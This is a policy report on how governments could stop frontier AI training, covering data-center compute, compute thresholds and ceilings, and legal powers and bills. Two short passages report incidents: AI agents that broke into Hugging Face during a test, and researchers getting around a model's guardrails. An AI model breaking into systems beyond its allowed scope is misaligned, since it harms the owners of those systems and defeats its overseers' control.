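Epoch AI also tracks individual data centers. On 16 September 2026, its *AI data centers* estimated that the 86 sites in the database held 44 percent of the world's AI compute. By early December, the database had grown to 99 sites and the estimate to 46 percent. The true share could be from 30 to 79 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the site data, so 21 to 70 percent of the world's AI compute is at sites the database does not cover.

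These were the five largest sites by power in late November 2026:

| Site | Owner | Main users | Power for computing | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
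| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The power figures exclude cooling, and Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The ranking also changes fast. In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, dated 6 November, New Carlisle was still first and Colossus 2 had only 946 megawatts.

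All five sites are in the United States, as is most AI compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China. (The similarity to the hyperscalers' 71 percent is a coincidence, since that figure measures who owns the chips rather than where they are.) If the US government wanted to halt frontier training, it could reach most of the world's capacity on its own. Without the United States, no government or group of governments could reach nearly as much.

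### How much compute one run needs

A developer would need about 32,000 chips to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the California law, in 90 days. This assumes that each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second but averages 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10^14, because it spends part of its time waiting for data. At that rate, one chip performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds).

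Against the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, 32,000 is about 0.16 percent.

That figure is, if anything, too high. It assumes a speed of 10^15 operations a second, which is for 16-bit numbers. The rated speed used to calculate H100-equivalents is about twice as fast because it is for less precise 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs now use. At that speed, the run needs only about 16,000 chips, or 0.08 percent of the stock. A developer willing to wait a year would need only about 8,000 chips, even at the slower speed.

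A frontier run uses such a small share of the world's chips that governments could control nearly all of the supply and still miss enough for a run. If inspectors accounted for 99 percent of the chips, which would be an extraordinarily good result, the missing 1 percent would still be 200,000 chips, enough for six such runs at once. Nvidia's stock of H200s could have supplied more than 20 runs, and so could the 660,000 H100-equivalents that smugglers are thought to have brought into China by the end of 2025.

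Chips exchange results constantly during training, so 32,000 of them in one well-connected cluster are far more useful than the same number scattered among hundreds of offices. A government therefore needs to locate the big clusters more than it needs to locate every chip.

Nearly 40 of the data centers in Epoch AI's June 2026 table were operating, and each had capacity for about 32,000 H100-equivalents or more, enough for a 10^26 FLOP training run in 90 days. Four of them were outside the United States, in China, Malaysia, Indonesia and Portugal. A 10^27 FLOP run would have needed about 320,000 H100-equivalents for the same 90 days. Only six sites had that many, all of them in the United States, and they belonged to five companies. If the larger run had used 8-bit numbers, somewhat under 20 sites would have been large enough.

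The number of sites a government would have to watch depends heavily on the size of the training run it wants to stop. For the very largest runs, it would have to watch only a handful. For runs of 10^26 FLOP, it would have to watch dozens of known sites plus an unknown number of others. A cluster of 32,000 H100s, enough for such a run, would draw only around 40 megawatts, and Epoch AI warns that data centers under 100 megawatts are harder to find. The chips would cost about $1.1 billion at the H100's 2022 price of $34,000 each, which a government or a large company could afford but most criminal groups could not.

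The giant sites raise a different problem because they could finish a training run quickly. If all of Colossus 2 could work on one run at 40 percent of its 8-bit speed, it would complete 10^26 FLOP in about a day. In practice, owners divide such sites among several jobs and customers, and the buildings may not all share a fast network. Still, an order that took a week to draft and serve could come too late to stop a run of that size.

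### What is making training more or less concentrated

The largest runs are becoming more concentrated. The hyperscalers' share of the world's chips is rising, and the leading developers are adding compute faster than everyone else. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. In May 2026 Epoch AI illustrated the trend with a scenario in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and keep growing a third faster than the total. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. The trend is unlikely to run so smoothly, and Epoch AI points out that the necessary spending would soon strain the whole economy. But it has continued since then, with Anthropic's spending on compute rising about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

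The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028, nearly twice the power of Colossus 2 today. If developers use these sites for larger and larger training runs, only a few places in the world will be able to host training for the newest models.

By contrast, more and more owners will have a cluster big enough for a training run of a given size. The capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, so 10^26 FLOP becomes a smaller fraction of the total every year. If the world's stock triples again in 2026, as Epoch AI thought likely in May, the 32,000 chips' share will fall from 0.16 percent to about 0.05 percent by the end of the year.

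Some suppliers are also losing ground to competitors. Broadcom, which helps Google produce its own chips, shipped enough of them in the third quarter of 2026 to equal 2 million Nvidia H100s, double the previous quarter and more than OpenAI's entire supply at the end of 2025. SK Hynix's share of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) market fell from 64 to 50 percent in a year as Samsung caught up. These shifts give buyers more choice but do little to weaken governments' control over the supply, because Google's chips are made in the same TSMC factories as Nvidia's, and Samsung and SK Hynix are both under South Korean jurisdiction.

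Changes in where data centers are located could matter more. The Stargate project in the United Arab Emirates, which OpenAI is due to use, should have about 250,000 H100-equivalents around the end of 2026 and 2 million by 2028. That would be more than Colossus 2 has now. An American order to halt training there would have to work through the companies involved or the supply of chips.

Developers are also learning to spread one training run over several places. *Data Centers 2026*, an industry ranking of the biggest campuses, describes training across multiple buildings and campuses as "a growing focus for the industry". Today the likely users are companies with several huge sites of their own, which a government would already know about. If the technique came to work well over ordinary connections between many smaller sites, a developer would no longer need one big cluster, so a list of big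 clusters would no longer show where frontier training could happen.

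## How does a compute limit work, and where would it be set?

A compute limit caps the number of operations a developer may use to train one model, or sets the number above which certain duties begin. The European Union and California already impose duties based on such thresholds. No government appears to have banned training above a set limit, but researchers and campaigners have proposed several bans, with ceilings that differ by a factor of a thousand.

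### Counting the operations

Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter per token. Parameters are, for this purpose, the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from, each a word or part of one. As a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working backward to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more operations. This gives a simple formula:

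training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than three times the EU's main threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of California's 10^26. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, was almost exactly this size.

Regulators can also calculate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their average speed and the length of the run. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second each, 16,000 chips would finish the same run in about 65 days. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide for both methods. If a developer's two figures were far apart, an official would have reason to question them.

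The formula assumes that every parameter is used for every token, which is no longer true of many models. In a "mixture of experts" model, each token passes through only part of the network. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion of them for any one token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold, while counting all of them gives 6 × 10^25, which is above it. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) criticizes existing policies for not settling the question and recommends counting all the parameters. But the smaller figure seems the better reading of a law written in operations, because it is the number of operations the chips actually perform.

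Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem. In this stage the model makes many attempts at a task, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour whatever worked. Much of the compute goes into generating the attempts, which is technically inference, so a developer could shrink the total by counting only the adjustments. California's law includes reinforcement learning in the count, whereas Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommended counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added around 1 percent, and at most about 14 percent in the large models they knew of. That reason is now weaker, because xAI's charts at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 showed reinforcement learning using about as much compute as pre-training. Leaving it out would roughly halve that model's count.

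Synthetic data raises a similar question, because developers often train small models on text that larger ones have written. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters writes a trillion tokens, and a model with 10 billion parameters is trained on them. Training the small model takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, while writing the text takes about 8 × 10^23, or thirteen times as much. An explanatory clause in the EU's AI Act suggests counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, but Hooker points out that most thresholds ignore it.

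Regulators also have to decide who is responsible for a model that several companies have worked on. According to the law firm Freshfields, the European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model above, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could use more compute than the EU's main threshold to modify that model and normally still not count as the provider of the new version.

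Heim and Koessler did not think the exact counting method was critical, because the compute used for leading models was growing about fourfold a year and would soon outweigh any differences between methods. This is fair for a rule that only requires reporting. Under a ban, developers would have every reason to train right up to the limit, and a twofold difference in the count would be worth suing over. Officials would also have to rely on the developers' own totals. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical means of checking them.

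### Thresholds that trigger duties

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a developer has legal duties, while a compute ceiling is an amount above which training is illegal. Every compute limit in force today is a threshold.

The EU has two compute thresholds. A model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP normally counts as "general-purpose" if it can generate language, or make images or video from text. Its provider must document it and respect copyright law. Above 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Both thresholds allow exceptions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech falls outside the general-purpose rules, and the provider of a model above 10^25 FLOP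 may try to show that it poses no systemic risk.

California requires developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations to report serious safety incidents, and the largest of them to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, used the same threshold. It required companies to tell the federal government about plans to train models above that threshold, or above 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and to share their security measures and safety tests. It also covered clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100 chips depending on the number format. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

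A developer that crosses any of these thresholds must file forms and run tests, but can then continue training. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how governments could strengthen a reporting duty. They would first require a risk assessment before each frontier run, and later require developers to get approval, as they already do for rocket launches and some biological experiments. Developers would then need a licence to train above the threshold, as some bills have proposed, and regulators could refuse a particular run without banning every run of that size.

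A fixed threshold also covers more models every year as compute gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. This growth means more work for regulators if the threshold only triggers reporting, but if it is a ceiling, more companies stand to lose from the ban each year the government waits.

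### Proposals for a ceiling

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit whose researchers think that superintelligence, AI far better than people at all mental tasks, would probably kill everyone if built with today's methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have each member state forbid any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Developers could train below 10^22 FLOP without approval. Runs between the two limits would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would see all the code and data and check that the developer was using only approved techniques. A treaty body could order a pause if the partly trained model looked dangerous, and could make exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP,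 for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

This ceiling is very low by current standards. Belfield estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is twenty times the limit. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which works out to roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so a company would need the inspectors' approval to train a similar model. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that already exceeded the ceiling in mid-2025. They set it below the level where they expected danger because nobody can tell before training what a model will be able to do, and because better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability.

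Existing models could keep running, including those with public weights, which states could not stop people from using. But the treaty would limit further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP, because states might be able to stop large modifications.

Inspectors can see chips, but they cannot see whether a training run has reached 10^24 operations, because the total also depends on how long the chips run. The draft treaty therefore also requires states to register every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, at half of their rated 8-bit speed, would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A secret cluster just under the registration threshold would be too slow to train a prohibited model from scratch, but it would reach the 10^23 limit on further training in about ten weeks.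 A group that started from public weights could therefore exceed that limit with hardware it never had to declare.

States would have 120 days to move all registrable clusters into declared sites and list the location, type and number of the chips, with serial numbers where they exist. Large data centers could stay where they are, in private hands, and run existing models under inspection. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. One rack of recent Nvidia servers is enough to require registration, so the register would include many universities and companies that have never tried to build a frontier model.

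The lower the ceiling on training compute, the smaller the clusters a government has to register. To keep the same two-year margin, it would need to register clusters above 1,600 H100-equivalents if the ceiling were 10^26 FLOP, but only those above 16,000 if it were 10^27. A lower ceiling leaves more room for error about which models are dangerous, but the government then has to find far more sites, and far smaller ones. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find 10,000 chips fairly easily, but think fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

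Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit concerned with AI risk, proposes a ceiling a thousand times higher. "How to not build AGI", a chapter of his online essay *Keep the Future Human*, recommends a cap of 10^27 FLOP on all the compute that goes into a model's output, including training. It also recommends limiting how fast a finished system can run to 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly the 16-bit speed of 100,000 H100s, because a limit on training alone would not restrict a system that gains its power by running on a huge cluster. Reporting duties would begin at 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second.

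When Aguirre chose a cap of 10^27, no developer had used that much compute. The cap may now affect the largest new runs, since the whole of Colossus 2 could reach it in about ten days, but almost all other runs would continue. Its main purpose is to stop a runaway to superintelligence. Aguirre accepts that a cap this high is a blunt tool that would probably not prevent AI capable of serious social disruption, and so combines it with strict legal liability and licences.

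Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, focus more on how to enforce a compute ceiling than on where to set it. They cite 10^25 FLOP as an initial ceiling that others use, but don't settle on a figure. Their "Compute Pause Button" would build the limit into the hardware. Chips would stop after a set number of operations, need a fresh licence to continue, or connect only to chips in a fixed group. A global registry, export controls and production quotas would support this. They also suggest that experts test new models on a broad set of tasks and lower the ceiling whenever one matches an earlier model's performance with less compute, keeping a wide safety margin because such tests are imprecise.

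The hardware part of this plan could not stop a training run today. Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to count and limit their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. A government acting now would have to rely on orders, inspectors and cutting off power.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has suggested a different kind of limit. His blog post *d/acc* (2025) argues for speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves, and includes a "soft pause" as an emergency fallback. According to Windows Central's quotation of the idea, the world would be able to cut its available compute by about 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. In Buterin's sketch, industrial AI hardware would run only while it received weekly signatures from three international bodies, and the signatures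 would work for all such machines or for none.

A 90 percent cut in compute would be far harsher on ordinary users than a ceiling, and possibly gentler on frontier training. Most AI compute serves people using finished models, so the cut would shut down much of that service. Yet even a hundredth of the chips sold by the end of 2025 would be enough for six 90-day runs of 10^26 FLOP, and a tenth for about sixty. Whether anyone could carry out those runs depends on which chips stay on. If the remaining chips were in scattered office machines, as the all-or-nothing signatures imply, they would be nearly useless for frontier training. If governments exempted a few big data centers for essential work, they would also have to forbid training there.

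| Proposal | Limit | What it would stop today | What it would leave running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP per run; 10^23 for further training of existing models | New general-purpose models of DeepSeek-V3's size and above | Existing models under inspection; small runs; approved exceptions |
| Keep the Future Human | 10^27 FLOP in total; 10^20 FLOP per second | At most the very largest runs and the very fastest systems | Nearly all current training and use |
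| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Not fixed; 10^25 FLOP as an example | At 10^25, new models with half of GPT-4's training compute or more | Smaller runs and most use of existing models |
| *d/acc* | 90 to 99 percent of the world's available compute | Most AI services and most large clusters | Whatever fits on the remaining chips |

### Whether compute tracks danger

All of these ceilings except Buterin's rest on the idea that more training compute means more danger. Sara Hooker argued in an essay, written while she led a research laboratory at the AI company Cohere, that this link is too weak to build rules on. Small models keep overtaking large ones. On a public leaderboard, the best score by a model with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years. A version of Llama 3 with only 8 billion parameters clearly outperformed Falcon, which has 180 billion.

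The gap between the two models is smaller in FLOP than in parameters. Falcon had more than twenty times as many parameters as the small Llama, but it learned from 3.5 trillion tokens while the Llama learned from about 15 trillion, so by the formula Falcon took roughly five times as much training compute. A fivefold difference is still about enough to put one model safely under a compute limit and another over it.

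Hooker has other objections. A count of operations does not measure whether a developer trained a model to refuse dangerous requests, so it cannot distinguish a careful company from a careless one. Techniques applied after training, such as letting a model reason step by step or look things up, can improve it as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. Researchers are also poor at predicting which abilities appear at which scale. No government has published a justification for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. The American order's separate threshold for biology shows what can go wrong. One model soon exceeded it sixfold without any obvious jump in risk, and a developer could avoid it by keeping biological data below half of the training set. Hooker would replace fixed numbers with a threshold that moves with each year's models and combine compute with other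 measures of risk.

Heim and Koessler accept much of this. They call compute "an even cruder proxy" for risk than for capability, because compute correlates only loosely with how well a model predicts its training data, which correlates loosely with capability, which correlates loosely with risk. But they think Hooker misjudges the purpose of a threshold, which is to serve as a first filter that picks out the few models that deserve a closer look and spares other developers the scrutiny. Compute suits this purpose because an official can estimate it before training starts, check it without seeing the company's secrets, and be fairly sure that a developer who uses less of it will get a weaker model. The finished model is then tested to determine what safeguards it needs, and the precautions can end if it turns out to be harmless.

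This is a convincing defence of the EU's and California's thresholds, because a mistaken report only takes up some staff time, and a threshold that misses some models is still better than none.

The case for using compute as a filter does not carry over to a ban, because the filter relies on somebody examining the model afterwards, and a ban on training leaves no model to examine. If the ceiling blocks a harmless model, nobody finds out. Heim and Koessler say that cruder measures should go with less definitive requirements, and that stricter requirements call for higher thresholds. The draft treaty does the opposite, placing its strictest rule at a tenth of the compute at which the EU starts to presume systemic risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns against letting compute thresholds feed directly into high-stakes decisions.

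A low ceiling also loses one advantage of a compute threshold, which is that it can spare smaller organizations. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million in computing time, so a threshold there affects only rich companies. At the same price per operation, a run of 10^24 costs about $700,000, which a start-up or a well-funded university laboratory could afford.

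Prohibition therefore needs its own justification, and Scher and colleagues offer one. They would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can measure that before a model exists, and by then it may be too late. They fall back on compute because a government can count it in advance. Their argument can hold even if compute is a poor guide to risk, as long as large runs are dangerous enough, on average, to justify stopping many harmless ones. That is hard to argue in an ordinary year, but it would be easier just after a disaster.

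Hooker's objection then matters most for models below the ceiling. Banning harmless models is expensive, but the ban fails at its purpose if it misses dangerous ones. Developers can make up for a smaller training run by using more compute when the model runs. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a rule covering compute for both training and use would depend on how people use each model. Aguirre's speed cap is one attempt at such a rule, but at 100,000 H100s it would still allow a great deal of compute.

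A temporary ban with a high threshold fits best with Heim and Koessler's reasoning. They allow for precautions based on compute alone if officials can lift them later, and for stricter rules if the threshold is high enough to affect only a few well-resourced companies. An emergency halt on training runs above 10^26 FLOP, with a review date and a way to apply for exemptions, would roughly meet both conditions. A decades-long ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would meet neither, and its supporters have to rely on the claim that the alternative could be extinction.

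After a disaster, officials would also know how much compute went into a model that had done great harm, which the people who chose 10^25 and 10^26 did not. A ceiling below that figure would at least have some evidence behind it. But it would offer little protection if the harm came mainly from the model's later training, its tools or how long it ran, because a developer could then build something just as dangerous without breaking the limit.

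## What legal powers could stop a training run?

No law in force in the United States, the European Union or China appears to give officials an explicit power to stop a company from training a model because it might be dangerous. Nearly all the rules apply later, when the company releases the model or sells access to it. American presidents have some older emergency powers that government lawyers could try to interpret broadly enough to cover a training run, and several bills from the last weeks of 2026 would create an explicit power to stop one.

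### Emergency powers in the United States

The Defense Production Act comes closest to a legal power to stop a training run. Congress passed it in 1950, early in the Korean War, to let the president steer private industry toward national defence. President Biden used one part of it in a 2023 order to make companies report large training runs. Another part lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for the same purpose. Under Commerce Department regulations, an allocation order can tell a company to stop making a product, to stop using certain facilities or to switch them to a different purpose. An official could cite these regulations to make the owner of a cluster take its chips off a training run. The Act also protects companies that obey such orders from claims for damages, which would matter to a cloud provider that had to break its contract with a developer.

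The War Production Board set a precedent in October 1942, when it used an allocation power worded almost identically to order America's nonessential gold mines to close. It wanted miners and machinery to move to metals the war effort needed. The owners sued for compensation and lost in the Supreme Court in 1958. But a government worried about a dangerous model would mainly want to stop the run, rather than free the chips for other work.

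Judges might not accept that as an allocation. In 1952 the Supreme Court blocked President Harry Truman's seizure of the steel mills during a labour dispute because Congress had not authorised it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to claim a power of vast economic importance, and a power to halt frontier training would surely qualify. The Act would therefore be a stronger basis for a temporary order to a few companies in the days after an attack than for an open-ended ban.

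The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is worded more broadly, but it applies only to threats that come in substantial part from outside the United States. Once the president has declared an emergency over such a threat, the government can block the use of property in which a foreign person or state has an interest. The law would suit a disaster caused by stolen weights in foreign hands much better than an accident during an American company's own tests.

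A training halt might survive at first even if its legal basis were weak. President Trump began imposing tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 in early 2025, and they lasted about a year before the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the Act did not authorize them. A judge could suspend a training halt much sooner, but might hesitate to in the weeks after a disaster.

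Export controls work better against training abroad than at home. The Commerce Department can refuse or set conditions on licences to export advanced chips to foreign data centers, and it can restrict the transfer of model weights. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the department wrote to Anthropic to require export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers had found ways around their safety guardrails. It calls this the first direct use of American export controls on model weights. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee can count as an export even inside the United States, so such a letter could disrupt a developer with many foreign researchers, though the developer could continue training with the rest of its staff.

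### State laws and the suit against OpenAI

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws aimed at frontier developers, but these laws give state officials little power to stop a training run. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks, which set out how a company will manage severe risks. California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a company had promised in its framework to pause training when a model showed a dangerous ability, continuing would break the law. But the fine would be small compared with the cost of a frontier run, which is tens of millions of dollars or more.

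New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version left this out. A federal bill would have overridden these two laws and Illinois's SB 315. Its *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) says the three laws have transparency, outside audits and incident reports in common.

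California's legislature passed a stronger rule, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have barred developers from starting to train a large model unless they could halt the training and shut down the model.

California can also go to court. On 16 November 2026 it sued OpenAI, whose AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a cybersecurity test in July. The state argues that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

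A judge's options depend on which law the company has broken. SB 53 provides for fines. California's Unfair Competition Law, which attorneys general often use against companies, also allows injunctions, which are court orders to stop or change a practice. When the state sues under a law that allows injunctions and shows that it will probably win, California judges presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The company can rebut this presumption by showing that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm.

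In principle, a court could order a halt to training. In August 2020 California won an injunction requiring Uber and Lyft to stop treating their drivers as independent contractors, a practice central to their business. An appeal court suspended the order within days, and in November voters approved an exemption for the companies before they had to comply.

A judge would also have to tailor the order to the wrongdoing. If OpenAI had run tests without proper containment, the natural remedy would be an order to contain them properly. To ban training, the judge would need evidence that the company could not train safely until it had fixed the problem. Because OpenAI is based in San Francisco, such a ban would bind it wherever its clusters were, but its rivals could keep training.

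### Europe and China

The European Commission has clear powers over models on the market. Since August 2026, the AI Act has allowed it to demand documents, test a general-purpose model, tell the provider to reduce a serious systemic risk and, as a last resort, restrict the model or have it withdrawn from sale in the EU. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

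But the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. The Commission's lawyers could argue that a provider has to manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, which sometimes means pausing its training. The developer would point to the exclusion and would probably have the stronger argument. The Commission's main threat against a company training in Texas is the loss of European customers.

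Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, promise to continue developing a model only if they find its systemic risk acceptable. Each company makes that judgement itself, although the Commission can question it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

China's main rules on generative AI date from 2023 and apply to services offered to the public. Before launch, a provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, which in practice works much like a release licence. Providers must also use lawful training data and explain its sources to inspectors. The rules do not cover companies or institutes that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, such as a laboratory training one for its own use.

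Chinese officials rely less on explicit legal powers than Western officials do. In 2025 regulators told large technology companies to stop buying certain Nvidia chips. They could presumably stop a training run the same way, with a private instruction that no company would want to challenge in court. If the Chinese government decided on a halt, the lack of a statute would probably not delay it for long.

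### The bills of late 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI before it at the start of December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table also includes two narrower federal proposals and one from California.

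| Proposal | Could it stop a training run? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Yes, by limiting what goes into development | Discussion draft in the House, with one Republican sponsor |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Its licence applies to release | Introduced in the Senate |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Yes in the July text, for one model at a time | Revised in November, without its Republican co-author |
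| "Kill switch" bill (Lieu) | It covers shutting down a model in an emergency | Announced in July, with support from both parties |
| Ban on superintelligence (Sanders) | Only for systems that meet the definition | Unveiled in September |
| Keeping Human Control of AI Act (Becker) | Yes, through compute limits set by the state | Introduced in the California Senate on 7 December |

The July version of Trahan's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), gives the most detailed description of an emergency power over training. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and the Secretary could issue it without warning if the danger was too close to allow for one. A final order would need written findings and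 would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan.

Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones would be crimes. At the maximum rate, a company that ignored an order would owe more than $70 million after eight days, roughly what Heim and Koessler estimated for the computing time of a 10^26 FLOP run. The order would also bind anyone who knowingly helped the developer to continue, probably including a cloud company that kept the chips running. It would extend to later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs or weights, unless the Secretary decided otherwise.

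This power applies to individual models, so it would be awkward to use against a whole industry. After a disaster, the Secretary could stop work on the successor to the model that had caused it. To halt all frontier training, the Secretary would need a separate finding about each company's next model, even if that company had done nothing wrong.

The July text defines a "frontier model" as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations and is available or in use, so a developer could also argue that an unfinished run has not yet produced a model that the Secretary can suspend. A court might well disagree, because the bill's definition of a developer includes companies that have only "initiated" such training, and the power over "development" would have little effect if it excluded unfinished runs.

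The July text would also have made this procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. It would have given the government a clear power over training, but would probably have ruled out using the Defense Production Act for the same purpose. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, with the full text to follow. Hashim and colleagues consider the revision the least prescriptive of the three bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

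Hashim and colleagues rate the SAFE AI Act as the strongest proposal. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs used to develop them, most obviously compute. For example, a company might have to promise that its next training run would use no more than twice the compute of its last. How much these limits slowed development would depend largely on whether CAISI could reject ones it found too loose. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

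The bill's emergency power seems to target models more than training runs. Representative Sara Jacobs says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that it would "stop dangerous models when they pose a serious and immediate danger". The Commerce Secretary would get this power almost immediately, but most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months.

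Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues see this as writing the Trump administration's current practice into law. That practice has changed quickly. Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* reports that the president's executive order of June 2026 expressly rejected mandatory licensing. A release licence would reduce the reward for training a dangerous model, but a company could still train one, and someone could still steal the weights.

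Two other federal bills differ widely in scope. Representative Ted Lieu's bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry.

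California's proposal addresses compute most directly. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* says that State Senator Josh Becker's bill would make large developers publish monthly, independently verified reports on how they divide their compute among reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services could then cap the compute used to build more capable systems, or delay a company's internal use of models that automate AI research. It would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is among the sponsors. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) says the wider package of bills also includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside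 AI Labs* (2026) says the package would also place safety auditors inside companies.

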